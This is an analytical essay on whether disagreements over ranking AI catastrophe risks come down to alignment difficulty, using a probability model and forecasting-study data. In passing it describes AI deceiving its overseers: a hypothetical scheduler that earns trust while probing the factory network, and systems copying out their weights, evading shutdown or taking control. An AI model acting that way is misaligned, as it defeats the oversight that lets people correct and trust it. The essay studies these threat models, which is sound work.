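# Do disagreements over AI risk rankings come down to how hard alignment is?

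## What are the sources of AI risk, and what is being ranked?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause, or help people to cause, harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who take this risk seriously mostly agree on a rough list of ways it could happen, but disagree about which matters most. Some worry most that AI systems will pursue goals nobody meant to give them. Others worry more about criminals and hostile states using obedient systems to do harm, a handful of people using such systems to take power permanently, or a race between companies and countries that nobody controls.

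One explanation is that people rank AI risks differently only because they disagree about how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably do what its makers intend. Testing this explanation first requires defining what counts as a separate risk, what it means to rank one risk above another, and what "hard" means.

### The sources of risk

In 2019 most writers on AI policy sorted the dangers into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, kept both categories and argued for a third, structure. For them, misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act with malice, such as by making deepfakes (realistic but synthetic video or audio) to disrupt politics. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Structure is the harm a technology does by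 changing the incentives of everyone around it.

Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to cause and widen the war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. The AI example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped rivals to track submarines and mobile missiles, even a state with purely defensive aims would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis.

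Zwetsloot and Dafoe classify risks by whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. For misuse it is the malicious user's, and for an accident it is the engineer's. For a structural risk, changing any one person's behaviour would barely reduce the danger. Real events are hard to sort this way, though. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the crash looked like both an accident and a structural failure. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because jerky stops would make the car look bad beside its competitors', at a time when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

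Dafoe is also a co-author of a much longer treatment from Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to be AI that at least matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They keep misuse, with the example of a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help, and they keep structural risks. The old accident category they split in two, according to whether the system "knows" that it is causing harm its developer did not intend:

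- A **mistake** is harm without that knowledge. An AI agent runs a power grid, is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout.
- **Misalignment** is harm with it. A system gives confident answers that survive human checking, although it has the information to tell that they are wrong.

"Knows" here covers any factor behind the harm that the system could in principle predict, even one that researchers could only read off its internal activations. So a lending model that marks down minority applicants is misaligned, while a chatbot that jokes about death with a user, unaware that the user is at a funeral, has made a mistake. Misalignment in this sense ranges from flattery to deliberately disempowering people in pursuit of a hidden long-term goal, the risk that most worries Shah and colleagues. People usually have that extreme in mind when they rank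 misalignment first. Its worst outcome is AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain lasting control over humanity.

Power concentration, the lasting control of everyone else by a small group of humans who use AI to get it, fits this scheme badly. Suppose a president replaces soldiers, police and officials with AI systems that obey him alone, so that no one is left who could refuse an order. Shah and colleagues observe that automation makes a bad actor less dependent on other people's help, but they define misuse as something a user does against the developer's intent. If the developer's own executives carry out the coup, their use of the AI doesn't conflict with the developer's intent, and if the AI obeys them perfectly, there is no misalignment either. They warn that their areas are not exhaustive, and power concentration needs its own place on the list.

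They also warn that the areas overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Two forecasters could both expect this but classify it under different sources of risk, and so appear to disagree about which source is larger.

### Four things a ranking can measure

When someone says that misuse is a bigger risk than misalignment, "bigger" can mean at least four things: more probable, more severe if it happens, larger in expected loss (probability multiplied by severity), or that extra work on it would do more good than extra work elsewhere. These measures can easily rank risks differently, as a made-up example shows. Severity runs from 0 to 100, where 100 stands for human extinction or something as bad, and the last column gives the expected loss that one additional research programme would remove.

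| Risk source | Probability | Severity | Expected loss | Loss removed by extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 20% | 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Power concentration | 10% | 50 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| AI takeover | 4% | 100 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

In this example, misuse is the most probable risk, followed by power concentration and then takeover. Ranking by severity reverses that order. Power concentration has the highest expected loss, with takeover close behind, but the next grant should go to reducing takeover risk because the extra programme would remove a tenth of the expected loss from takeover and only a fiftieth of the loss from power concentration. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about which risk is "the main one" until each said which column they were ranking by.

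Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and set aside mistakes and structural risks for different reasons. They leave out mistakes because they think severe harm from them is significantly less likely, and because ordinary safety engineering can reduce it further. They leave out structural risks because an AI developer has little power over them, and addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. This omission doesn't imply that structural risks rank below misuse in expected loss, and Shah and colleagues call them a much bigger category.

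The fourth measure therefore depends on who is using it, so a government and an AI company could agree on every probability and still be right to put different risks first. It also depends on what others are already doing, since the hundredth team to work on a problem usually achieves less than the second.

Estimates of probability can also differ because they assume different conditions. One person may estimate the chance of AI takeover on the current path, with thousands of people working to prevent it, while another estimates the chance if everyone stopped that work today. The two figures can be very different even if both people agree about the world.

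Two people might agree to rank risks by expected loss, for example, and make the same assumptions about future work, yet still rank the risks differently. These are the disputes that differing views on how hard alignment is might explain.

### How hard is alignment?

Alignment difficulty is how much work and skill it takes to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. People who discuss it tend to treat it as a spectrum. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a spectrum from very easy to impossible and divides it into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can avert it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than they are, or dictate values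 to it.

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a graph of how hard alignment might be. Its scale runs from trivial, through building the steam engine and the Apollo moon programme, to solving the P versus NP problem, and ends at impossible. P versus NP is an open question in computer science: whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. A person's view on this graph is a spread of probability along the scale rather than a single point.

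Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, placed himself on the graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). If the whole job were to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, he writes, the difficulty would be somewhere between trivial and the steam engine, and he would expect to succeed. He thinks an Apollo-sized problem is still very possible, because the evidence so far comes from the easy version of the problem, in which humans can read what models produce and judge it for themselves. He is somewhat sceptical of anything as hard as P versus NP. Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, similarly describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, because the models are not yet really superhuman.

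The steam engine comparison leaves unclear what anyone would have to do to align AI. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) is more useful here because it defines each level by the weakest technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. At level 1, a system does the common-sense version of what people ask, more or less by default. At level 10, alignment is impossible in principle.

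**Level 2** is the world in which reinforcement learning from human feedback is enough. People rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they rate highly. This works if developers do it diligently and across a wide range of situations. One possible reason, Martin suggests, is that training naturally favours honest and obedient strategies because they are simple, even where a less honest one would score slightly higher.

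At **Level 6**, judging behaviour is no longer enough, however good the judges are. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), a sequel to Martin's article, illustrates this with an imaginary factory scheduler named Planner, which has acquired the goal of getting more computing power through some quirk of training. Planner earns trust by producing excellent schedules. Meanwhile, it studies the factory's network for weaknesses and passes up small opportunities while it waits for one that is certain to work. Its schedules would all receive favourable ratings and deserve them, so overseers need interpretability tools to catch it. These tools let them examine the processes inside the model and penalise those that go with deception.

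At **Level 9**, no change to deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies all of today's leading systems, would be enough to make AI safe. Safety would require a fundamentally different way to build AI, and Martin called the hopes of finding one "pretty thin". By this point on the scale, he also assumes a sudden jump in capability that makes earlier methods obsolete, so developers cannot learn what they need from experiments on weaker systems.

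The levels only rank difficulty, so level 8 is not necessarily twice as hard as level 4. Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. The level can also differ from one AI system to another. In 2023 he guessed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, needed something between levels 2 and 3, and that its successors might need more.

The word "enough" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a technique keeps working however capable the system becomes, or only that it aligns a system capable enough to reduce the remaining danger, for instance by doing alignment research. Two people with the same views about the techniques can therefore report different levels.

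Martin says his scale measures the technical problem, not how hard it is to avoid catastrophe overall. Developers under commercial pressure might deliberately hand important decisions to systems that chase crude targets. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* treats this as a choice rather than an alignment failure, and notes that it can happen at any level of difficulty. Low difficulty doesn't guarantee safety from AI takeover either. A reply to Hubinger, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, describes a developer who knows how to align a superintelligent system but skips the work for fear that a competitor will get there first. The writer's off-the-cuff estimate is a 10% chance of extinction through misalignment even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence. Hubinger expects success if the problem is no harder than building a steam engine.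 People disagree about whether a developer's haste should count as part of "difficulty". Conversely, there is no takeover if nobody builds the dangerous system, even if alignment is at level 9.

### What makes a belief a crux

A belief is a crux for someone if changing it would also change their conclusion in a dispute. Suppose Tom and Maya are arguing about whether to go hiking on Saturday. Tom wants to stay at home because he expects rain, but he would go if the forecast were dry, so rain is a crux for him. Maya wants to go and doesn't mind getting wet. She may well agree that it will probably rain, and a worse forecast wouldn't change her mind. She would change her mind if she learned that the path was closed.

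Two people can disagree about a belief that is relevant to an argument without its being a crux for both of them. To find out whether it is, one has to ask each person what they would conclude if they were wrong about it. The claim that people rank the sources of AI risk differently only because they disagree about how hard alignment is can be called the single-crux hypothesis. It is stronger than the claim that alignment difficulty is a crux for many people, because it implies that two people who agree on the difficulty, and who mean the same thing by "rank", will put the risks in the same order whatever else they disagree about.

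## Why might one belief settle the ranking?

The argument for the single-crux hypothesis is short. The version below combines points from different writers, who made them mostly while explaining how their own priorities would change if alignment turned out easier or harder than they expect.

1. The harder alignment is, the likelier an AI takeover becomes.
2. The harm that people do with obedient AI doesn't depend on how hard it was to make the AI obedient.
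3. An AI takeover leaves little room for the other catastrophes, while preventing the others does not prevent a takeover.
4. People who rank the risks differently agree on everything else that affects the ranking, or differ too little for it to matter.

If all four hold, people who rank the risks differently must disagree about alignment difficulty.

### The premises

Harder alignment makes takeover more likely almost by definition. Takeover requires systems whose goals differ from what people intended, and for the same amount of effort, a harder problem leaves more such systems. Easy alignment reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it.

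The premise about obedient AI comes from Martin. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* he assumes that someone will build transformative AI and reasons that the misuse risk from aligned systems is then the same however hard they were to align. If a terrorist group gets a system that reliably follows instructions and asks it to design a virus, the virus is just as dangerous whether the developer needed six months or ten years to make the system reliable. Martin concludes that misuse is a relatively bigger problem the easier alignment is.

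The same reasoning applies to power concentration. The essay *alignment is not all you need* describes a hypothetical world that has solved alignment, prevented ordinary misuse and agreed to deploy only systems that do what their users intend. Whoever controls those systems would still control most of what the world can produce. Advanced AI might replace workers altogether, unlike the machines of the industrial revolution, which made workers more productive.

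The premise that takeover crowds out the other risks applies when alignment is hard. If misaligned systems have taken lasting control of the world, no human can become its dictator. Good behavior by every criminal and president beforehand wouldn't have prevented the takeover, because it didn't need their help. But if the world avoids takeover, what people do with AI is still a concern.

In 2023, Anthropic applied this reasoning to an optimistic scenario in which alignment is easy. In that scenario, it saw the main dangers as toxic output, deliberate misuse, the effects of widespread automation and shifts in power between countries. If catastrophic safety failures were very unlikely, Anthropic expected structural risks to be among the biggest remaining risks, and said it might then shift some of its effort to helping policymakers address them.

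Martin's article lists the main dangers at each level of his scale. At level 1 they are misuse and developers who recklessly train powerful systems on bad objectives. At level 2 he worries about structural pressure, which could lead companies to train systems on crude targets such as share price or self-reported life satisfaction. At level 4 he adds deception, which arises by default in systems that understand their own situation. At level 8 he adds a sudden jump in capability. The human causes remain as alignment gets harder, but more and more other dangers are added to them.

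None of this shows that people agree on everything else, and neither Anthropic nor Martin claims that they do. Anthropic calls the difficulty of alignment one particularly important dimension of uncertainty, which leaves room for others that could also change the ranking. The single-crux hypothesis depends on the fourth premise, which could be false even if the first three are true.

### An illustrative model

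A small probability model shows how much follows from the first three premises alone. Its numbers are invented to illustrate how the beliefs interact, and they are not estimates of the actual risks.

The chance of an AI takeover, *m*, is the product of three chances:

*m* = *g* × *d* × *t*

- *g* is the chance that people build AI systems that pursue long-term goals, and come to rely on them.
- *d* is the chance that those systems are misaligned, given how hard alignment is and how much effort goes into it.
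- *t* is the chance that the misaligned systems succeed in taking lasting control.

Each chance is conditional on the previous step having happened, so *t* applies only to misaligned systems that people have already built.

The other two sources count only if there is no takeover, and the chance of that is 1 − *m*. Power concentration has an overall chance of (1 − *m*) × *p*, where *p* is its chance in a world without a takeover. A misuse catastrophe has an overall chance of (1 − *m*) × *u*, where *u* is its chance in such a world. Both could happen in the same world.

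Suppose that *g* is 0.8, *d* is 0.3, *t* is 0.5, *p* is 0.10 and *u* is 0.06. Then *m* is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 12%. Of the remaining 88%, 10% goes to power concentration and 6% to misuse, which makes 8.8% and 5.3% of the total. The table shows how these results change with *d* when the other inputs stay the same.

| Chance that the AI is misaligned (*d*) | AI takeover | Power concentration | Misuse |
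|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 6.4% | 3.8% |

Takeover goes from last place to first, so the core of the argument works. Two people who disagree only about whether the systems will be misaligned can rank the risks differently. Easier alignment also raises the probability of misuse from 3.8% to 5.9%, because people are more likely to remain in charge and able to do harm. But most of the change in the ranking comes from takeover, whose probability varies by a factor of eighteen.

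Takeover is more probable than power concentration exactly when *m* is greater than (1 − *m*) × *p*, or equivalently when the odds of takeover, *m* / (1 − *m*), are greater than *p*. With the numbers above, takeover passes misuse when *d* reaches about 0.14 and passes power concentration when *d* reaches about 0.23. A small disagreement about how hard alignment is can therefore change which risk ranks first, while a large one can leave it unchanged. Someone who puts *d* at 0.2 and someone who puts it at 0.25 almost agree about alignment but name different risks as the most probable. Someone at 0.25 and someone at 0.9 disagree much more, but both put takeover first.

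Two more general results follow from the formulas, whatever the numbers.

**If *m* is more than one half, takeover is the most probable source, whatever *p* and *u* are.** The probability of power concentration is at most 1 − *m*, which it reaches only if it is certain to happen in every world without a takeover. Since 1 − *m* is then less than one half, power concentration is less probable than takeover. The same goes for misuse. Someone who believes *m* is more than one half will therefore put takeover first, however much they distrust presidents or fear terrorists.

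However, believing that alignment is very hard may not be enough to make someone rank takeover first. With *g* at 0.8 and *t* at 0.5, *m* can't exceed 0.4 even if misalignment is certain. Someone who thought alignment was hopeless but put *p* at 0.7 would give power concentration 42% and takeover 40%.

**Whether power concentration ranks above misuse never depends on *d*.** Both probabilities have the same factor, 1 − *m*, which cancels when they are compared. Power concentration is therefore 0.10/0.06, or five thirds, as probable as misuse in every row of the table. If one person fears a coup most and another fears an engineered pandemic, and both think takeover is less likely than either, nothing they could learn about alignment would settle their dispute, because they disagree about *p* and *u*.

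So even under assumptions chosen to favor it, the single-crux hypothesis can explain where takeover ranks but not the order of the other risks.

### Where does *d* come from?

Alignment difficulty is how much work the problem takes, whereas *d* is the chance that the work fails. Estimating *d* from difficulty requires judging how likely each degree of difficulty is and how likely developers are to fail at each.

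Take a person who gives Anthropic's optimistic scenario a probability of 50%, the intermediate one 40% and the pessimistic one 10%. Suppose she thinks that the chance of ending up with misaligned systems is 4% in the first case, 45% in the second and 100% in the third. Her *d* is the weighted average:

0.5 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.30

This is the value in the middle row of the table, where takeover comes first. A second person assigns exactly the same probabilities as she does to how hard the problem is, but expects developers to work harder on it. He thinks they would fail in only 20% of intermediate cases. His *d* is 0.20, which gives takeover 8% and power concentration 9.2%, so he ranks power concentration first.

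The two of them agree on how hard alignment is as an engineering problem, but they still rank the risks differently. A defender of the hypothesis could define "difficulty" to include how much effort people will actually make. The belief would then be about companies and governments as well as technology, and it would be much less surprising that so much depends on it.

Effort matters most in the intermediate scenario because, by definition, it makes little difference in the other two. Someone who is nearly sure that alignment is very easy, or nearly sure that it is impossible, will have about the same *d* whatever she thinks of the developers.

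### Yudkowsky and Soares: the extreme case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the alignment problem for more than two decades. The central claim of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think it hardly matters who builds the AI or what the builders want to do with it.

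*Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, part of the online material that accompanies the book, rejects the common proposal that well-meaning developers should hurry so that worse people don't get there first. It argues that modern techniques don't produce AI that does what its operators intend, and that today's engineers have almost no chance of fixing this in time. "The AI’s preferences aren’t sneezed onto it by whoever’s standing closest," it says. On this view, a kind developer and a cruel one would both end up with a system that wants neither kindness nor cruelty.

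MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* gives the fuller argument. It is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, and its main steps correspond closely to *g*, *d* and *t*.

On *g*, MIRI argues that a system which can complete long, complicated tasks will behave as though it had goals. Plans keep going wrong, so such a system has to foresee obstacles and persist until it gets past them. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no desires in the human sense but never stops trying to win, whatever its opponent does. AI companies are trying to build systems with this kind of persistence because it is useful.

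On *d*, the argument is that training shapes observable behaviour but doesn't reliably instil the goals behind it. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which served that purpose until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similar stand-ins for the goals developers want, and expects these to diverge from the intended goals once the system is much more capable. Tests on weaker systems wouldn't reveal the problem, just as you learn little about whether someone would abuse great power by watching him play a board game when he knows you are watching. So developers would have to get alignment right the first time a system could take over. MIRI doesn't expect a well-funded crash programme to succeed, because too few people could tell a sound proposal from a fatal one.

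On *t*, MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years' worth of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that physical experiments would slow them down, but not by enough to give everyone else a chance. The AI system would also have a motive, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and humans could threaten it by building a rival.

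MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. In the model, that means *m* is at least 0.9. Power concentration and misuse then each have a probability of at most 0.1, even if both were certain whenever takeover didn't happen. MIRI says a developer who builds a superintelligence won't control it ("the ASI has you"). Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an obedient superintelligence to exist, so they don't need an opinion on whether a president or a company would abuse one.

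Yudkowsky and Soares's ranking depends on more than an extreme belief about alignment, so it doesn't fully fit the single-crux hypothesis. A product of three chances can exceed 0.9 only if each of them does, and if they are all equal, each must be about 0.97. Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore be more than 90% confident that people will build goal-pursuing superintelligence, that it would be misaligned, and that it would win. Someone could accept everything they say about alignment, so that *d* is 1, and still think that a misaligned system would usually fail to take over. If *t* were 0.1 and the rest of the baseline stayed the same, the chance of takeover would be 8% and the chance of power concentration 9.2%.

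MIRI's remedy also has little to do with *d*. It wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can align it, which MIRI thinks could take generations of researchers. In the model, a halt works by lowering *g*, even if nobody learns anything about alignment in the meantime.

A review of the book in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, makes a similar point about how much Yudkowsky and Soares need to establish. The reviewer finds their central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first two correspond roughly to *d* and *t*, but the model doesn't include the third.

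### What the model leaves out

The most important omission from the formula (1 − *m*) × *u* is misuse of earlier, weaker AI. The formula counts misuse only in worlds where takeover doesn't happen. But a group could use AI to design and release a dangerous virus years before any system was capable of taking over. A later takeover wouldn't undo that harm, so hard alignment gives no reason to worry less about this kind of misuse.

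Suppose there is a 3% chance of an early misuse catastrophe, whatever *d* is. At the baseline, this raises the total chance of misuse to about 8%, still a little below power concentration at 8.8%. When *d* is 0.9, misuse is ahead, at about 7% to power concentration's 6.4%. The order of the human risks now depends on alignment difficulty, because only misuse has a part that a takeover can't pre-empt. Takeover also no longer has to come first whenever *m* exceeds one half, since someone could consistently think an early misuse catastrophe 70% likely and a later takeover 60% likely.

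A defender of the simpler model could reply that weak systems will probably cause less severe catastrophes, and that by the time AI could help somebody kill nearly everyone, it would also be capable enough for takeover to be a real danger. That may be right about severity, but a ranking by probability still has to count smaller catastrophes, such as an attack that kills a hundred million people.

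The model also keeps *p* and *u* fixed while *d* changes, which is doubtful for power concentration. When *d* is 0.9, the chance of no takeover is 64%, and 36 of those 64 points come from worlds where people built misaligned systems that then failed to take control. A would-be dictator in one of those worlds has an army that may not obey him, so his chances ought to be lower than in a world where the systems are loyal. A terrorist who only needs a set of instructions may be less affected. The risk of power concentration should therefore fall more than the risk of misuse as alignment gets harder. That would support the single-crux hypothesis a little, since difficulty would then have some effect on the order of the human risks as well.

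Accidents and structural risk also have no terms of their own. Structural harm that requires humans to still be in control could be added in the same way as misuse, as (1 − *m*) × *s*, and its rank relative to misuse and power concentration would then not depend on *d* either. But competition also affects the earlier steps. Anthropic expects rapid, disruptive AI progress to make it harder to build AI carefully, which would raise *d*. Two forecasters who expected the same takeover could then classify it differently, one as misalignment and the other as structural risk.

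Beliefs about difficulty could also affect *g*. Martin and Anthropic hope that, if alignment turns out to be extremely hard, researchers will be able to demonstrate it and the world will stop. If *d* were 0.9 and this evidence persuaded governments to act, so that *g* fell to 0.1, takeover would have only a 4.5% chance. It would rank last, below misuse at 5.7%, even though alignment would be nearly hopeless.

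This depends on people finding out in time, and Anthropic warns that they may not. The most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A system that behaved well even on very hard tests might be deceiving its testers, like the imaginary scheduler Planner. After watching the same system pass the same tests, one researcher could lower her *d* while another left his unchanged.

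Finally, the model ranks the risks by probability, not by where extra work would do the most good. If it ranked them by the value of extra work, takeover would not steadily rise as alignment got harder. Anthropic expects technical safety research to make the most difference in intermediate scenarios. In optimistic scenarios there is little left for it to fix, and in pessimistic ones it is unlikely to help much, except by providing evidence of the danger. A funder who thought alignment very easy and one who thought it impossible might therefore both hire policy experts, the first to work on automation and the balance of power between countries, and the second to work on halting AI development.

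## What have surveys and structured debates measured?

If people disagree about AI risk only because they disagree about how hard alignment is, their risk estimates should converge once they all assume alignment has been solved. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, asked two groups whose risk estimates differed by a factor of 250 to estimate the risk under almost exactly that assumption.

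The study grew out of a tournament that FRI ran from June to October 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, estimated the chances of several catastrophes by 2100. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do over the next few years. They had an incentive to persuade each other, but neither group changed its estimates much. Critics suggested that the two sides hadn't argued for long enough, or that the people who could best make the case for AI risk hadn't taken part.

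### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports an "adversarial collaboration" that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran in April and May 2023 to test these objections. In this format, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would move them. The eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected each of them to say more than 10%. FRI began its search for them with names from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

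The study's main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. A permanent dictatorship over eight billion people wouldn't count, nor would an AI takeover that left most people alive. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers without extinction. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction confusing.

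The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, argued on a forum and met in pairs for video calls every two weeks. In a closing survey, each group could state the other's best arguments in roughly the terms the other group used. Yet the skeptics' median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell only from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted since the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding the other side's arguments therefore explains little of the gap between the groups.

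### How to measure a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. For the event in each question, participants estimated how likely it was and what the risk would be if it happened. Their estimate of the risk if it didn't happen follows from those two answers and their overall risk estimate.

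An event that would completely change someone's mind is not very useful as a crux if it will almost certainly never happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weighted each change of mind by its probability. They call the result the value of information (VOI). If *U* is the AI catastrophe and *C* is the event:

VOI = P(*C*) × *K*(P(*U* given *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *K*(P(*U* given not *C*), P(*U*))

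*K* is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*K*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The logarithms are to base 10. If a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, *K* is the average amount she gains by saying *q* instead of *p* when *q* is right. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%.

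Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her estimate of the risk to 28% if they do and lower it to 15.7% if they don't. *K* is about 0.0080 in the first case and 0.0027 in the second, so the VOI is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so the answer to this question is worth about 2% as much.

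The second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), shows whether an answer would bring two people closer together. Their disagreement, *D*, is *K* added up in both directions. If their estimates are *a* and *b*, this simplifies to:

*D* = (*a* − *b*) × log(odds of *a* / odds of *b*)

VOD = *D* now − [P(*C*) × *D* if *C* happens + P(not *C*) × *D* if it doesn't]

The two people usually disagree about P(*C*) too, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. A positive VOD means they should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative one means they should expect to disagree more.

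The question that did best on this measure was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The example pair was a skeptic, alias Blake, and a concerned participant, alias Yael.

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in points | *D* |
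|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Their compromise probability for the event is 22%, which makes their expected disagreement about 0.466, a little over 5% less than it is now. Rosenberg and colleagues say the gap would shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48, apparently because they applied that percentage to the gap in points. The average of the gaps in the table is about 21.7, so the gap would narrow by closer to one point. About 95% of the disagreement would remain even with the best question they found. The gap would narrow mostly because Yael would worry less if the event didn't happen, and the two would disagree more if it did.

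### If somebody solved alignment

Another question asked participants to suppose that by 2030 there was a "theoretical in-principle solution to the alignment problem" that most people who had thought about it carefully expected to work. The table gives each group's median answers for this and five other events. Before participants supposed anything, the groups' medians were 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (concerned) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Chance of it (skeptics) | Risk if it happens (skeptics) |
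|---|---|---|---|---|
| An in-principle alignment solution | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |
| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |
| War between major powers for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
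| Evaluators find models that can replicate and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1.0% |

In the study, an alignment solution lowered the concerned group's median from 25% to 2%, more than any other event did, but did not change the skeptics' median. By this measure, alignment difficulty was a crux only for the concerned group.

This supports part of the single-crux hypothesis. If alignment were solved, the gap between the medians would fall from about 25 percentage points to about 2, so most of the concerned group's extra worry depends on alignment being unsolved. But the concerned median would still be twenty times the skeptical one. The skeptics' median would stay at 0.10%, which could have two explanations. Some skeptics may have already expected people to solve alignment in time, so the news would not change their estimate. Others may have thought that even a misaligned AI would fail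 to kill everyone. Several skeptics made each of these arguments elsewhere in the study.

The skeptics' beliefs about difficulty could still matter if learning that alignment was nearly impossible would make them much more worried. The study had no question about that case. Their estimate if no solution appears by 2030 doesn't help, because they already thought that outcome 95% likely. Someone who starts at 0.10% and gives a solution a 5% chance can't go above 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105%, when none arrives, however much difficulty matters to them. The closest thing to a test of that case is the question about evaluators, which raised the median skeptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%.

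By VOI, the alignment question was among the concerned group's five most informative questions with an answer by 2030. Its VOI was still only about 1.5% of a perfect oracle's, because the group thought a solution so unlikely. The median VOD was slightly negative. In the likely case that no solution appears, the concerned participants would become a little more worried and the skeptics' views would not change. For a funder, the fall from 25% to 2% is more useful for learning what would change minds, while the VOD is more useful for learning what will probably be settled by 2030.

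There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact figures. Experts chosen by the concerned team would decide whether a solution counted, and skeptics had little reason to defer to them. Participants were also supposed to spend only about ten minutes on these forecasts. On a different question, about whether AI would cause two escalating disasters by 2030, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk if that happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought. When the same group spent about an hour on a nearly identical question, the median was 17%, so an event that had looked like very bad news now looked reassuring.

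### How the groups divided the risk

Most of the study was about the total risk, so it gives little evidence about which source each group would put first. The exception is a survey, suggested by a participant, in which everyone divided the possible futures up to 2100 among eleven mutually exclusive outcomes, six of them clearly bad. "Very low well-being" means that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10, compared with about 5.7 in 2020 to 2022.

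| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Humans intentionally use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction through accidents or side effects | 3% | 0.01% |
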